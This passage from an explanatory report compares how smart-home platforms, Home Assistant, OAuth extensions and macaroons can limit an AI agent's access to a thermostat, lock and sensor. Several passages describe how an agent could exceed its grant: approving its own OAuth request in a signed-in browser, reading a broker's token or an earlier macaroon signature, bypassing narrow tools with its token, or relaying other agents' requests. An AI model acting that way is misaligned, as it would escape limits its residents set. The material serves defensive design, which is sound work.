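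None of the November 11 changes lets a resident choose which devices an agent can use. GoogleWatchBlog's report on the next release, dated November 25, highlights cameras, media, energy and lighting. So at the start of December it was probably still unclear whether a resident could limit an agent to some devices.

For the example grant, the two ways into Google Home compare as follows.

| Dimension | Verified app | Home MCP |
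|---|---|---|
| Device | Chosen by type, or individually if sensitive | Every device, as Constantin reported |
| Action | Reading and control come together | The same, except that Google blocks unlocking and some other actions |
| Parameter range | No setting for 16 to 21 °C | No known setting |
| Duration | Until someone removes the app | No known expiry |
| Onward delegation | Developer policies forbid passing on data without Google's consent | The same policies probably apply |

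A verified app comes closer to enforcing the resident's limits on device access, and Home MCP is safer for the front door. Neither can keep the agent within the resident's temperature range. The rule in the last row is only contractual and, as with Matter, can't stop the agent from relaying a second agent's requests.

### SmartThings and the 2016 study

SmartThings describes each device as a set of capabilities, which hold attributes and commands much as Matter's clusters do. The lock capability, for example, has an attribute for whether the door is locked, along with commands to lock and unlock it.

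Fernandes, Jung and Prakash examined an earlier version of this system in *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (2016). At the time, SmartThings ran third-party apps on its own servers, so the researchers couldn't inspect the platform directly. They collected the source code of 499 apps and 132 device handlers (programs that translated between SmartThings and specific devices). They compared the access each app had with the access its code used, and ran tests to confirm how the platform behaved.

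They found two causes of excess privilege. First, capabilities were too coarse. An app that locked the door automatically needed only the lock command, but the capability also gave it the unlock command. As a result, 55% of the apps had access to commands or attributes they didn't use. Second, when a user let an app use one capability of a device, the platform gave the app all the others too. More than 40% of the apps had gained capabilities this way that they had neither requested nor used.

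These figures measure unused authority and don't show that any of the apps was malicious. The researchers built their own attacks to show how the excess could be exploited. One app looked like a battery monitor and asked only to read battery levels. Once the user connected it to a lock, it could also receive the lock's event messages, which included the PIN codes people set. Another attack planted a new code in a lock. The battery monitor is the more worrying example for an agent, because it only had to receive messages to get the codes.

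Samsung has since replaced the SmartThings system that researchers studied, retiring the old apps, written in the Groovy programming language, around the end of 2022. Newer apps run on their developers' servers and call a SmartThings web interface. During installation, the user chooses which devices the app can use, and the app can request permission to read a device, send it commands, or both.

This comes closer to the example grant than Google's switches do. An app could get permission to read the sensor and the lock, and to read and command the thermostat, but only if the developer writes it to request exactly that. Permission to send commands applies to the whole device, so like Matter's default privileges, it can't separate locking from unlocking or specify a temperature range.

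Residents with some technical skill can grant access more quickly with a personal access token. The resident creates the token on a Samsung web page, selects the kinds of access it allows and gives it to the agent program. This requires no app review or separate consent screen. Any program that can make web requests can use the token, so Samsung doesn't need to support the agent specifically.

The permissions on that page are much broader than those an app can request. The resident can let the token see or control all devices, but she can't limit it to the thermostat. It is also a bearer token, though Samsung has made theft less dangerous by shortening the lifetime of these tokens. Tokens created before the end of 2024 could last up to 50 years, while newer ones expire after 24 hours. An agent that needs access for 30 days would need a new token every day, so a properly installed app suits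 the example grant better. If the resident uses a token anyway, she could tick only the read permissions and set the heating herself.

### Alexa

Alexa's main permission system works in the opposite direction, giving Alexa access to other companies' devices. To connect a thermostat, the resident enables a skill, which is an add-on from the thermostat's maker, and signs in to her account with that maker. In this process, called account linking, the maker's cloud gives Amazon a token through OAuth, and Amazon can then send commands to the thermostat. Account linking doesn't authorize an outside agent to control anything through Alexa.

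Account linking usually covers every compatible device in the resident's account with the device maker. The resident can remove a device from Alexa afterwards, but Alexa's access token may still cover it. Disabling the maker's skill ends the link.

Anyone within earshot can tell Alexa to lock the door. To allow unlocking by voice, the resident must switch it on in the Alexa app and set a PIN, which the speaker must give each time. Like Google's block, this treats unlocking differently from locking, but it is weaker against an agent, which could repeat a PIN it had read in a note or a chat. Home MCP lets agents play messages through a Google speaker, and if an Echo, Amazon's own smart speaker, is in the same room, it might act on them. The PIN would protect the lock unless the agent knew it, but the lights and the thermostat would have no such protection.

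Alexa remains more closed to outside agents than Google Home. A September 2026 Tom's Guide comparison of the platforms describes Alexa+, Amazon's own assistant, as the center of Amazon's ecosystem. In 2025 Amazon announced tools that let Alexa+ pass tasks to other companies' agents, which is different from letting those agents operate the home. The example grant therefore has no obvious equivalent in Alexa. The resident would do better to connect her agent to the thermostat by another route and keep Alexa for her own voice commands.

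### Apple Home

Apple gives apps access to a home through HomeKit, its framework for smart-home software. The first time an app requests access to the resident's home data, the iPhone prompts her to allow or refuse it. She can change her answer later in the phone's privacy settings. The permission covers the whole home, and she can't limit it to particular devices or actions, so an app that needs only the thermostat can also see the lock.

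Apple Home can limit people's access more precisely. A resident can invite someone to share the home and decide whether that person may control it remotely or add and edit accessories. Since iOS 18, residents can also invite guests, who can use only certain devices, such as locks and garage doors, and only at times the resident sets. The example grant needs the same kinds of device and time limits. But Apple designed guest access to let people with Apple Accounts into the home, so it doesn't help an agent that should adjust the heating but never control the lock.

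The resident could create an Apple Account for the agent and invite it as an ordinary member of the home. The agent could not add accessories, and she could remove it without changing her own password. But it could still control the lock and everything else, and it would need an Apple device or app to act through.

Tom's Guide describes Apple Home as relying entirely on Siri and Apple's own frameworks. An outside agent can still control devices through an app that has HomeKit permission and forwards the agent's requests. The app's developer could restrict those requests to the thermostat and to 16 to 21 °C, but Apple would see only the app, which has access to the whole home. If the thermostat supports Matter, the resident would do better to share only that device with a second controller and give the agent limited access there. The agent then couldn't reach the rest of her Apple home through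 that controller.

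## How Home Assistant grants access on a self-run hub

A resident who doesn't want to depend on a large company's platform can run her own hub with Home Assistant, open-source software that she installs on a machine at home. It connects to devices from many makers and represents each device function as an entity. A front-door lock, for example, might have one entity for the lock and another for its battery.

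Suppose the hub in the example home now runs Home Assistant. Two separate limits could apply to the agent. The first is its login, which gives it the permissions of a particular account. The second is a list of exposed entities, which determines what Home Assistant's voice assistant, Assist, can see and control. Some of the tools for outside agents follow the same list, but it doesn't restrict what the agent does with its login outside those tools.

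### What an account can do

Home Assistant makes the first account the owner, which manages the other users and always has every permission. Other accounts can be administrators or ordinary users. When someone logs in, Home Assistant issues an access token to send with each request and a refresh token for getting new access tokens.

A user can also create a long-lived access token in her profile and paste it into a program. According to Automated Home, a program with this token can use Home Assistant's programming interface as that user. The resident should treat this bearer token as permanent and plan to delete it herself when the example grant ends on day 30.

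Home Assistant's developers designed a permission system that could limit what an agent does through an ordinary account, but in December 2025, Home Assistant's *Permissions* still labeled the system experimental and "not enabled or enforced yet". In this design, users belong to groups, and each group has a policy on which entities its members may read, control or edit. A policy could let the agent read the lock without controlling it. Permissions from several groups add up, so a broad policy in one group overrides a narrow one in another.

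Administrator status is more useful. The developer documentation, mirrored in Chinese at hasscn.top, includes a check that lets only administrators change certain settings. In July 2025, Home Assistant's *Authentication* still warned that other accounts had the same access as the owner's. That warning no longer applies to the AI tools, some of which require an administrator. The agent should have its own non-administrator account, but the resident can't rely on that account to keep the agent away from the lock.

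### What the exposure list covers

Home Assistant 2024.6 was the first version to let language models from Google and OpenAI control a home. Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home* explains why the project gave them its smallest interface, intents, which are the fixed types of request that Assist understands. Models can use intents to control devices and get information about them, but not to create automations or do other administrative work. Residents already had a page for choosing which entities Assist could use, so the same page could limit the models. The project also expected models, especially small ones, to make more mistakes when they had more tools to choose from, and it planned to give each agent one focused set of tools at a time.

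Home Assistant's official MCP server, introduced in version 2025.2, at first gave outside agents access only to Assist's interface and the exposed entities. This was still the case in July 2025.

The server now offers several sets of tools, and Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes two of them. One, Device control, contains Assist's tools and covers only exposed entities. The other is called Home Assistant, like the software, though "full-access set" would be a clearer name. It lets an agent read every entity, the logs and the history, and perform any action, regardless of which entities the resident has exposed.

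Home Assistant 2026.10, released on October 7, 2026, lets a resident turn on the server with one click. According to the project's notes, reproduced in Releasebot's *Home Assistant Release Notes* (2026), new setups expose every set of tools, including any that other software adds later. The release also added a set of tools for KNX, a system that connects a building's controls. These tools can write values directly to the connection the controls share, and in a home with KNX, the agent would get them by default.

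In October, Clubic's *Home Assistant ouvre grand les portes de votre maison à ChatGPT* reported that the devices an agent could reach still depended on the permissions residents had configured. By late November, the official documentation showed that this was true of Device control but not of the full-access set. Servers that residents set up before the new option existed keep their earlier selection of tools.

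By default, the server's main address now also accepts only administrators, so every agent that connects there has an administrator's token. The resident can turn off both defaults. She can also make the main address read-only, which would suit an agent that only answers questions but would prevent this one from setting the heating. Each set of tools also has its own address, where these options don't apply. The Device control address accepts ordinary accounts, so a guest with an ordinary account could still connect an agent there.

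### Setting 18 °C through the official server

For the example grant, the resident would create an ordinary account for the agent, expose only the entities it needs and give the agent program the Device control address. The program opens Home Assistant's OAuth login page, where she signs in with the agent's account instead of her own. A request for 18 °C then takes these steps:

1. The agent program sends the tool call to the Device control address with its access token.
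2. Home Assistant identifies the agent's account from the token.
3. It checks that the resident has exposed the thermostat.
4. It sends the new setting to the thermostat.
5. It returns the result to the agent program, which passes it to the model.

A request for a camera that the resident hasn't exposed fails at step 3. A request for 22 °C passes, because the list contains entities and not temperatures. The lock is a bigger problem because device control doesn't separate seeing an entity from controlling it, so an agent that can check the lock can probably unlock it too. According to Home Assistant, Claude asks the user before it calls any tool, so the user might catch an unwanted unlock command. But that check is part of the agent program, and another program might not have it.

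The resident could get closer to the example grant by exposing substitutes for the real devices. Home Assistant lets users build template entities, whose values and actions they define themselves. One such entity could show whether the door is locked and offer no way to change it. Since version 2026.10, a template entity can also be a thermostat, and the resident could have it pass a temperature setting to the real thermostat only if the value is from 16 to 21 °C. The agent would see only the two substitutes and the occupancy sensor.

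The substitute devices have an advantage over the limits inside a Matter thermostat, which apply to everyone. The resident can still set the real thermostat to 23 °C on a cold evening without changing the agent's range. But the agent and Assist share one exposure list, so if her family wants to unlock the door or choose 23 °C by voice, she has to expose the real devices to the agent too. She should also test the substitutes with a request for 22 °C, since a mistake in her rule could let it through.

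### The same command with a long-lived token

Now suppose the resident pastes her own long-lived token into the agent program and lets it use Home Assistant's general programming interface:

1. The agent program sends the new temperature to the hub with the token.
2. Home Assistant identifies the resident's account from the token.
3. It checks for administrator status if the request needs it, and the resident is an administrator.
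4. It carries out the request.

According to Home Assistant's documentation, the exposure list applies to Assist and Device control, not to tokens, so Home Assistant wouldn't check it here. The agent could set the temperature to 30 °C, unlock the door, and view the camera if the resident has added it to Home Assistant. Google's block on unlocking has no equivalent here. A token from an ordinary account would prevent some administrative changes, but the agent could probably still unlock the door as long as per-user permissions remain unenforced.

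The official server's OAuth login has a similar weakness. It uses Home Assistant's ordinary authentication system, and the documentation doesn't describe a token that works only for Device control. If the model can read the token and send its own web requests, it could probably bypass the narrow tools and use the general interface. For the same reason, turning off the MCP server on day 31 may not be enough, so the resident should also delete the agent's tokens or its account.

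Community developers have built MCP servers with more administrative tools than Device control offers. According to SmartHomeScene, one of them, ha-mcp, lets an AI do significantly more than the official integrations do. Another, listed in Glama's MCP server directory, can change areas, devices and the helper entities that automations rely on. It needs a long-lived token and a path to Home Assistant's configuration folder, which may contain credentials for other services.

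Some of these servers can also create new ways into the home. ha-mcp can accept requests at a long, random web address, with further authentication optional. Without that authentication, the address is a bearer token, and a resident who pastes it into a chat shares her access to the server. Hass-MCP, another community server, comes with a warning that its network mode lets anyone who can reach its port unlock doors or restart Home Assistant. By default, it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. If the resident changes that setting so her laptop can connect, a compromised camera on the same network may be able to send the same commands.

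The table compares the two routes, without the substitute entities.

| Dimension | Device control, ordinary account | The resident's long-lived token |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Exposed entities only | Every entity in Home Assistant |
| Action | Seeing and controlling come together | Any action, including administrative ones |
| Parameter range | No setting for 16 to 21 °C | No setting |
| Duration | Until she revokes the login | Until she deletes the token |
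| Onward delegation | The agent can relay requests | Anyone with a copy can use it |

Substitute entities would meet the second and third rows on the Device control route, but they can't restrict the long-lived token.

### A worked setup from June 2026

In *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup*, Bhutani (2026) connected Anthropic's Claude to the Home Assistant server in his house. He didn't want to open the server to the internet, so he installed an MCP proxy, a small translating program, on his Mac. He created a long-lived token, which Home Assistant displays only once, and pasted it into the Claude desktop app's settings file, next to the server's local address.

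After a restart, Claude had tools to turn devices on and off, adjust the climate, control media players, set timers and broadcast notifications. When asked about the home, it reported that the bedroom's ceiling lights were at about 52% and the air conditioning at 24.2 °C. Bhutani then had it check his device list for duplicates, abandoned entries and confusing names, and he was pleased with the results.

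The token kept Bhutani's main password private, as he says. He also describes it as a permanent, encrypted passport that grants specific administrative controls, but a long-lived token carries the authority of the account that created it, regardless of which tools Claude had. The token was also stored in an ordinary settings file, where any program able to read the file could copy it. The proxy kept his server off the internet, but the readings Claude described still had to leave the house because Claude is a cloud model.

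His audit is also a fair argument for giving an agent broad access, since an agent can't find an abandoned entity that its tools don't show. This kind of maintenance requires a view of nearly everything for an afternoon, while the example grant covers three devices for a month. A resident who wants both would do better to connect the agent twice and cancel the maintenance login when the work is done. The read-only option would suit the first part of the maintenance, when the agent looks for problems and the resident decides what to change.

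In a poll accompanying the article, 35% of the 396 votes were for read-only access with guardrails, and 30% were for full access. Readers chose whether to take part, so the poll is weak evidence about households in general. The most popular answer resembles an option that Home Assistant now offers but leaves off by default.

### What the owner gains and takes on

Running the hub at home can let commands reach devices without passing through the maker's cloud. Home Assistant stores its data locally, including the history of events in the house, and the owner decides what to share. Because the code is open, researchers can check how it enforces the exposure list, which they can't do with Google's servers. Since Home Assistant's *2026.9* (2026), the Activity page explains why something changed. This is more useful if the agent has its own account, because actions it takes with a resident's token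 probably appear as the resident's.

But not every device works locally. Version 2026.10 added a SolarEdge integration that reads a solar inverter over the home network without an account, and a Willow integration that gets plant sensor readings from the maker's cloud. Makers can also withdraw local access. The same release removed an older SolarEdge integration because the company had disabled the local interface that integration used, through firmware updates that began in 2020.

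Using a cloud-based agent can also expose a local hub to the internet. Claude connects to the official server from the cloud, even through the desktop app, so the hub must accept outside connections. The resident can allow this through Home Assistant Link, a paid service called Home Assistant Cloud until December 2026, as mobiFlip's *Home Assistant 2026.12 bringt neue Steuerung und 15 Integrationen* reports. Strangers can then try to log in too. Home Assistant advises a strong, unique password and offers multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity. Until version 2026.9, login attempts through the paid service all appeared to come from the local machine. The owner can now see and ban their real addresses.

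Version 2026.12 was due to add a switch that requires each phone or computer connecting remotely through Link to present a certificate stored on it, according to SmartDomotica's *Home Assistant 2026.12 in beta*. The switch is off by default, and the owner has to set up the certificates first. With the switch on, a stolen password would not be enough to get in through Link. But a cloud agent also connects through Link and may have no certificate to present, so the switch could lock it out too.

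The resident could avoid this by running the agent inside Home Assistant, which can use a model on her own hardware through software such as Ollama. She then doesn't have to keep a hub token on the laptop or open the hub to the internet for the agent. She chooses the tool sets for each agent, and Home Assistant doesn't let voice devices use the full-access set. According to Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol Client*, an agent inside the hub can also use tools from outside MCP servers, but only after the owner allows them for that agent.

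A Home Assistant owner also has to judge the software she adds herself, or rely on other users who have read the code. In November 2026, version 2026.11 added a catalog of community extensions to the settings. The Home Assistant team neither checks nor officially supports these extensions, according to *Home Assistant 2026.11*, a report by the German site ifun.de. Google, by contrast, decides which types of device a verified app may request before a resident sees the consent screen.

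## Passing limited authority from a person to an agent

Neither Google Home nor Home Assistant has a ready-made setting that restricts an agent to temperatures between 16 and 21 °C, and access to both lasts until someone removes it. A credential could include temperature and time limits if the system that issues it can express them and the system that receives it checks them. Which limits a credential can include depends first on how the agent gets it.

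### Four ways to equip an agent

An agent with the resident's own password can do everything she can, including change the password. Online shops already have this problem with shopping agents. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's agent, in September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals*, Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself as an agent and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta replied that the credentials go into secure storage that the model never reads. This storage reduces the risk of a leak through the model's context, but the agent still looks like the customer to the shop. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026), an announcement of a product for agent sign-in, calls this impersonation rather than delegation.

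A long-lived token, such as those Home Assistant issues, gives an agent the same access as the account it belongs to, but the resident can delete the token without changing her password.

With an OAuth grant, the agent gets a token of its own that expires soon and covers only the scopes the resident approved.

The fourth option is a broker, a program that keeps the credential and makes the call on the agent's behalf. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys two research designs. MiniScope relays an agent's requests during a session, so the agent never holds a reusable credential. In SUDP, the user approves a standardized description of one operation, and a custodian with the credential runs only an operation that matches it. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes a similar product that companies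 can already buy, a gateway that keeps a company's credentials and gives agents short-lived tokens that each work for one tool.

| Method | What the agent program stores | Narrowest possible limit | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident's password | The password | None | She changes it |
| Long-lived token | A bearer token | Whatever the account may do | She deletes the token |
| OAuth grant | A short-lived token, often with a means of renewing it | Whatever the server's scopes can express | She revokes the grant, or it expires |
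| Broker | A credential for the broker | Any rule the broker can check | She removes the agent from the broker |

A broker suits the example home well. A small program could hold the hub's token and accept only three calls: read the sensor, read the lock's state, and set the heating between 16 and 21 °C. But it has to run where the agent can't read its files. If the broker and the agent share an account on the laptop, and the agent can run commands there, the agent may be able to open the broker's settings and take the token. The broker also has to authenticate the agent, so the agent still needs a credential, which OAuth can supply.

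### The OAuth flow for a home agent

Suppose the hub offers an MCP server over the web. Before the agent can use it, the resident goes through OAuth's authorization-code flow, which Model Context Protocol sets out as follows:

1. The agent program contacts the MCP server without a token. The server returns an error, which should name the scopes it requires, and a link to a description of itself.
2. The program uses that description to find the authorization server, which signs the resident in and issues tokens. This may run on the hub or elsewhere.
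3. The program identifies itself, preferably with the web address of a public document that describes it and lists the addresses to which the browser may return.
4. The program generates a random secret, called the verifier. It then opens the resident's browser at the authorization server, with a link that contains a hash of the verifier, the scopes and the address of the MCP server.
5. The resident signs in on that page and approves the request.
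6. The authorization server sends the browser back to the program with a short-lived code.
7. The program sends the code and the verifier to the authorization server.
8. The authorization server checks both and returns an access token, often with a refresh token.

The verifier protects the code, which passes through the browser, where another program might intercept it. The link in step 4 contains only

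challenge = SHA-256(verifier),

encoded as text. In step 8, the authorization server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge. A thief who has the code and the challenge can't work back to the verifier, so the code is useless to them. This technique is called PKCE, and MCP clients must refuse to continue if the authorization server doesn't support it.

PKCE doesn't verify that a person clicked "approve", so an agent that can control a browser where the resident is already signed in may be able to approve its own request. She should complete step 5 on her phone or in a browser profile the agent can't control.

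### Renewing and revoking the grant

An access token might last ten minutes, which limits how long a thief can use a copy. The agent program gets the next one by sending its refresh token to the authorization server, so the resident doesn't have to approve anything again. For the example grant, the authorization server would have to refuse all renewals after day 30 and make sure the last access token expires no later than the grant.

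A refresh token is more useful to a thief than an access token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires authorization servers to replace the refresh token at each use if the client can't reliably keep a secret, which is usually true of a program installed on a laptop. If a thief and the agent both hold a copy, one of them will eventually present a token that the other has already used. The authorization server can treat this as a sign of theft and cancel the whole grant.

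When the resident revokes the grant, the agent can no longer renew its access, but a token it already holds may still work. If the hub checks every token with the authorization server, the agent's next request fails. If the hub verifies signed tokens itself, the current token works until it expires. The second method lets the heating keep working when the internet connection is down, but the agent may keep its access for up to ten minutes after the grant is revoked.

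Revocation also can't undo what has already happened. Zhou and Zhang point out that canceling an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request that a service has received, and that nobody can recall data that has reached someone else. If the resident removes the agent just after it asks for 21 °C, the thermostat may still change, and the agent's provider may still hold a month of occupancy readings.

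### Tokens tied to a server, a key and a person

Plain OAuth specifies little about where a token is valid, who may present it or who originated the request. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has published extensions for each of these.

RFC 8707 ties a token to one server. The agent program names the server in its request, and the authorization server records that name in the token as its audience. A malicious recipe service that relies on the same authorization server could take the token the agent sent it and try it on the hub, but the hub would reject the token because its audience is wrong. An attacker who steals the hub's own token from the laptop can still use it on the hub.

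RFC 9449, known as DPoP, deals with that theft by tying the token to a key. The agent program creates a key pair, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With each request, the program signs a short proof that covers the request's type and address, the time and a hash of the token. A copied token doesn't work without the private key. As with a Matter certificate, malware that can use the key on the laptop can still gain access.

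RFC 8693 lets a program exchange one token for another, and the new one can name both the person and the agent. The essential part of such a token might read:

```json
{
  "sub": "resident",
  "act": { "sub": "heating-agent" },
  "aud": "https://hub.example/api"
}
```

The hub can then record that the heating agent acted for the resident, and apply stricter rules to it than to her. If the heating agent passes a task to a second agent, another exchange can put the second agent's name in the outer "act" field and nest the first agent's name inside it. Under the standard, servers base their decision on the current actor and treat earlier ones as information only. The chain is therefore useful in a log, but the authorization server has to issue a narrower token to reduce what the second agent may do.

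### The example grant as a structured request

OAuth scopes are plain strings, such as "thermostat:set". A developer could define a scope for 16 to 21 °C, but would then need another for every range a household might want. RFC 9396 lets the agent program send a structured request instead, which for the example grant could look like this:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "home_control",
    "locations": ["https://hub.example/mcp"],
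    "identifier": "occupancy-sensor",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "valid_until": "2027-01-09T09:00:00Z",
    "onward_delegation": false
  },
  {
    "type": "home_control",
    "locations": ["https://hub.example/mcp"],
    "identifier": "front-door-lock",
    "actions": ["read_lock_state"],
    "valid_until": "2027-01-09T09:00:00Z",
    "onward_delegation": false
  },
  {
    "type": "home_control",
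    "locations": ["https://hub.example/mcp"],
    "identifier": "thermostat",
    "actions": ["set_heating"],
    "min_celsius": 16,
    "max_celsius": 21,
    "valid_until": "2027-01-09T09:00:00Z",
    "onward_delegation": false
  }
]
```

This example covers all five dimensions of a grant approved on December 10, 2026. The standard defines the first four fields of each entry. The other fields are invented, and the hub's maker or a standards body would have to define what they mean.

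RFC 9396 requires an authorization server to reject any request that contains an unknown type or an entry that doesn't fit its type's definition. A hub that doesn't recognize the "max_celsius" field would therefore refuse the request. If it ignored the field instead, it would allow 30 °C as well as 21 °C.

As with Matter, the ban on onward delegation is only partly enforceable. The authorization server can refuse to issue a token to a second agent, but it can't stop the first agent from relaying the second agent's requests.

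Some of these techniques are already sold, though not for homes. Help Net Security reports that Envoy, from the identity company Descope, combines structured requests with key-bound tokens. A shop could use it to let an agent place orders but not change payment methods. This description comes from Descope's announcement and isn't evidence of how well Envoy works.

### Deriving the grant with macaroons

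With a structured request, the agent has to go back to the authorization server for any change. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues at Google introduced in 2014, let whoever holds a credential narrow it without contacting anyone. This process, called attenuation, derives a weaker credential from a stronger one by adding restrictions that cannot be removed.

Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and produces a short code. Only someone with the key can compute the right code for a new message, and the code doesn't reveal the key.

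The hub starts with a secret key K, which never leaves it, and an identifier for the resident's grant. It computes

sig(0) = HMAC(K, id)

and gives the resident's app the identifier and sig(0). This first macaroon carries all her authority over the hub. The app then adds restrictions, called caveats, and uses each signature as the key for the next:

sig(i) = HMAC(sig(i−1), caveat(i))

Three caveats produce most of the example grant:

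- **caveat(1):** the operation is "read occupancy", "read lock state" or "set heating"
- **caveat(2):** if the operation is "set heating", the temperature is from 16 to 21 °C
- **caveat(3):** the time is before 9:00 UTC on January 9, 2027

The app gives the agent the identifier, the three caveats and sig(3), but none of the earlier signatures. When the agent asks for 18 °C, it sends these with the request. The hub recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with sig(3). It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat. A request for 22 °C passes the signature check but fails caveat(2).

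The agent can add a limit because it has sig(3). To limit a helper to reading the occupancy sensor, it writes this limit as caveat(4), computes sig(4) = HMAC(sig(3), caveat(4)) and passes on the result.

It can't remove a limit, because every way of doing so needs a signature it never received:

- If the agent drops caveat(3), the hub's calculation ends at sig(2). The agent has only sig(3), for which sig(2) was the key, and HMAC doesn't reveal its key.
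- If it changes 21 to 30 in caveat(2), the hub computes a different sig(2) and therefore a different sig(3). To produce a match, the agent would need sig(1).
- If it adds a looser caveat, such as "16 to 30 °C", the old one still applies. The hub requires all caveats to be true, so the set of permitted requests after each step is the previous set intersected with the new caveat. It can shrink or stay the same, but it can't grow.

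This protection fails if the agent can find an earlier signature. If the resident's app runs on the same laptop as the agent and stores sig(0) in a file the agent can read, the agent can use it to make a credential without any caveats, so the phone is a better place to store sig(0).

Macaroons are a poor fit for the last row of the grant because they make it easy to pass authority on. The hub could require proof of a key on the laptop, much as DPoP does, but the agent could still relay requests for others. Any device that checks macaroons by itself also needs K, which would let it create new macaroons with full authority. Keeping K on a single hub is safer than keeping it on a dozen devices from different makers.

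A caveat alone also can't enforce a limit on a total. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent authorized to buy one item that passes this authority to two helpers. Each helper stays within its limit by buying one item, but together they buy two. A caveat that allows four temperature changes a day has the same problem if two helpers each get a copy. The hub needs one shared counter, which it must check and update in a single step so that two helpers can't both use the last change.

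The same survey mentions CAPMAS, which uses a model to choose an agent's permissions for a task and macaroons to restrict them afterwards. The macaroons keep later agents from gaining permissions, but they can't correct a first choice that was too broad. If the model includes "unlock" in the first macaroon, every later agent can receive that permission.

### What MCP requires

The current version of MCP went live on July 28, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Its core authorization rules list only one of the four extensions above, RFC 8707, among the standards they use. Clients must name the server a token is for, even if the authorization server ignores this, and servers must reject tokens issued for any other server. Clients must still send access tokens as bearer tokens. The rules express permissions as ordinary scopes, so the structured request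 for the example grant would need support beyond the core rules.

The ban on passing tokens through follows from the audience check. If the MCP server forwarded the agent's token to the hub's internal interface, the hub would have to accept a token issued for a different service. It would then have no basis for rejecting a token that a careless or malicious service had collected elsewhere. Token exchange would be a good way for the server to get its own token for the hub, because the new token could still name the resident and the agent. If the server instead uses one powerful credential for everyone, the hub's log shows only the server and not which resident or agent made the request.

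The July version also requires clients to check which authorization server sent a code. Suppose the agent connects to both the hub and a recipe service, and an attacker controls the recipe service's authorization server. The attacker could try to trick the client into handing over the code that the hub's authorization server issued. The client now compares the sender's address with the one it recorded before opening the browser, and stops if they differ. According to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), this kind of attack is more common with MCP because one client typically connects to many servers. But authorization servers aren't yet required to include their address in the response, and if one neither includes it nor advertises that it does, the client continues without the check.

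The Model Context Protocol's (MCP's) rules on scopes can conflict with least privilege. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the client should ask for every scope the server advertises. That list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use, but a careless hub maker could include "lock:control".

Under the second rule, a server that refuses a request because the token doesn't cover it should name the missing scopes. A client acting for a user should then request a new token that covers both the old scopes and the missing ones. If the agent tries to unlock the door, the resident may therefore see a page requesting permission for it to do so. If she approves it once without much thought, the agent keeps this permission along with the others. A hub could avoid this by never offering the unlock scope to agents.

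Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not follow the current rules. The rules also don't apply to any server, old or new, that runs as a local process and takes its credentials from its settings, as in Bhutani's setup with Claude and Home Assistant. A resident who connects her agent this way gets none of the protection described here.

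Companies have an easier way to manage such grants. In June, Carleton (2026) announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* that an MCP extension for this purpose was stable. An organization decides centrally which servers its staff can use, and employees get access when they first log in. A family normally has no central login system, so each resident has to approve each server separately.

### Proposals for identifying agents

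MCP clients can identify themselves with a public document on the web, but the document identifies only the program requesting access. It is weak evidence for a program on a laptop, because the browser returns to an address on the laptop after approval, and any program there could impersonate the client by using the same kind of address. Model Context Protocol states that the document can't prevent this impersonation by itself and advises authorization servers to display a warning. An agent-identity standard would ideally let the hub establish which agent is requesting access, who is responsible for it and what that person allowed.

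*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a user to delegate limited authority to an agent. The design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard built on OAuth. It has three tokens, all of which a service can check. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third records that the user has authorized the agent and within what limits. The paper also suggests translating permissions written in ordinary language into structured rules that people can audit. This would help a resident who can say "keep it between 16 and 21" but would never write JSON. A model may translate the permission incorrectly, so she should see the resulting rule before she approves it.

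Standards work was still at an early stage in late 2026. The IETF's OAuth group held a series of online meetings in September and scheduled more for October. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, reports that the group was examining whether OAuth's old assumptions still hold when software agents act with less direct human involvement. She cautions that the proposals differ in maturity and that discussing a proposal in the group doesn't make it a standard.

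The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has published a white paper called *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization. According to Biometric Update, NIST's proposed principles are distinct identities for agents, limited permissions and human oversight of sensitive operations. These principles match what the example home needs, but unlike RFC 9396, they aren't a specification that a hub maker can implement. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine also mentions OIDC-A, a draft that would add details about agents and chains of delegation to OpenID Connect. The piece argues that the problem is now a lack of adoption rather than a lack of awareness.

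In October 2026, Meta and the software company Sierra published draft 0.1 of the Personal Agent Protocol, which is meant to let agents deal with businesses. According to Help Net Security, it lets a business publish the addresses agents should use, verify which agent is calling and tie the session to that agent's key. A thermostat maker could perhaps adopt it for its cloud service, but a thermostat that takes commands directly over the local network would need something simpler.

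### When the server doesn't check

Every credential described so far depends on a server to enforce its limits. In early 2026, Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that proved he owned the vacuum. Fortune (2026) reported that the servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

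The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, the original report, describes a live demonstration that its reporter watched. Azdoufal's laptop cataloged 6,700 devices in nine minutes and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. The reporter then gave him the serial number of a vacuum that a colleague was reviewing. Azdoufal could tell that it was cleaning the living room with 80% battery left, and he produced an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.

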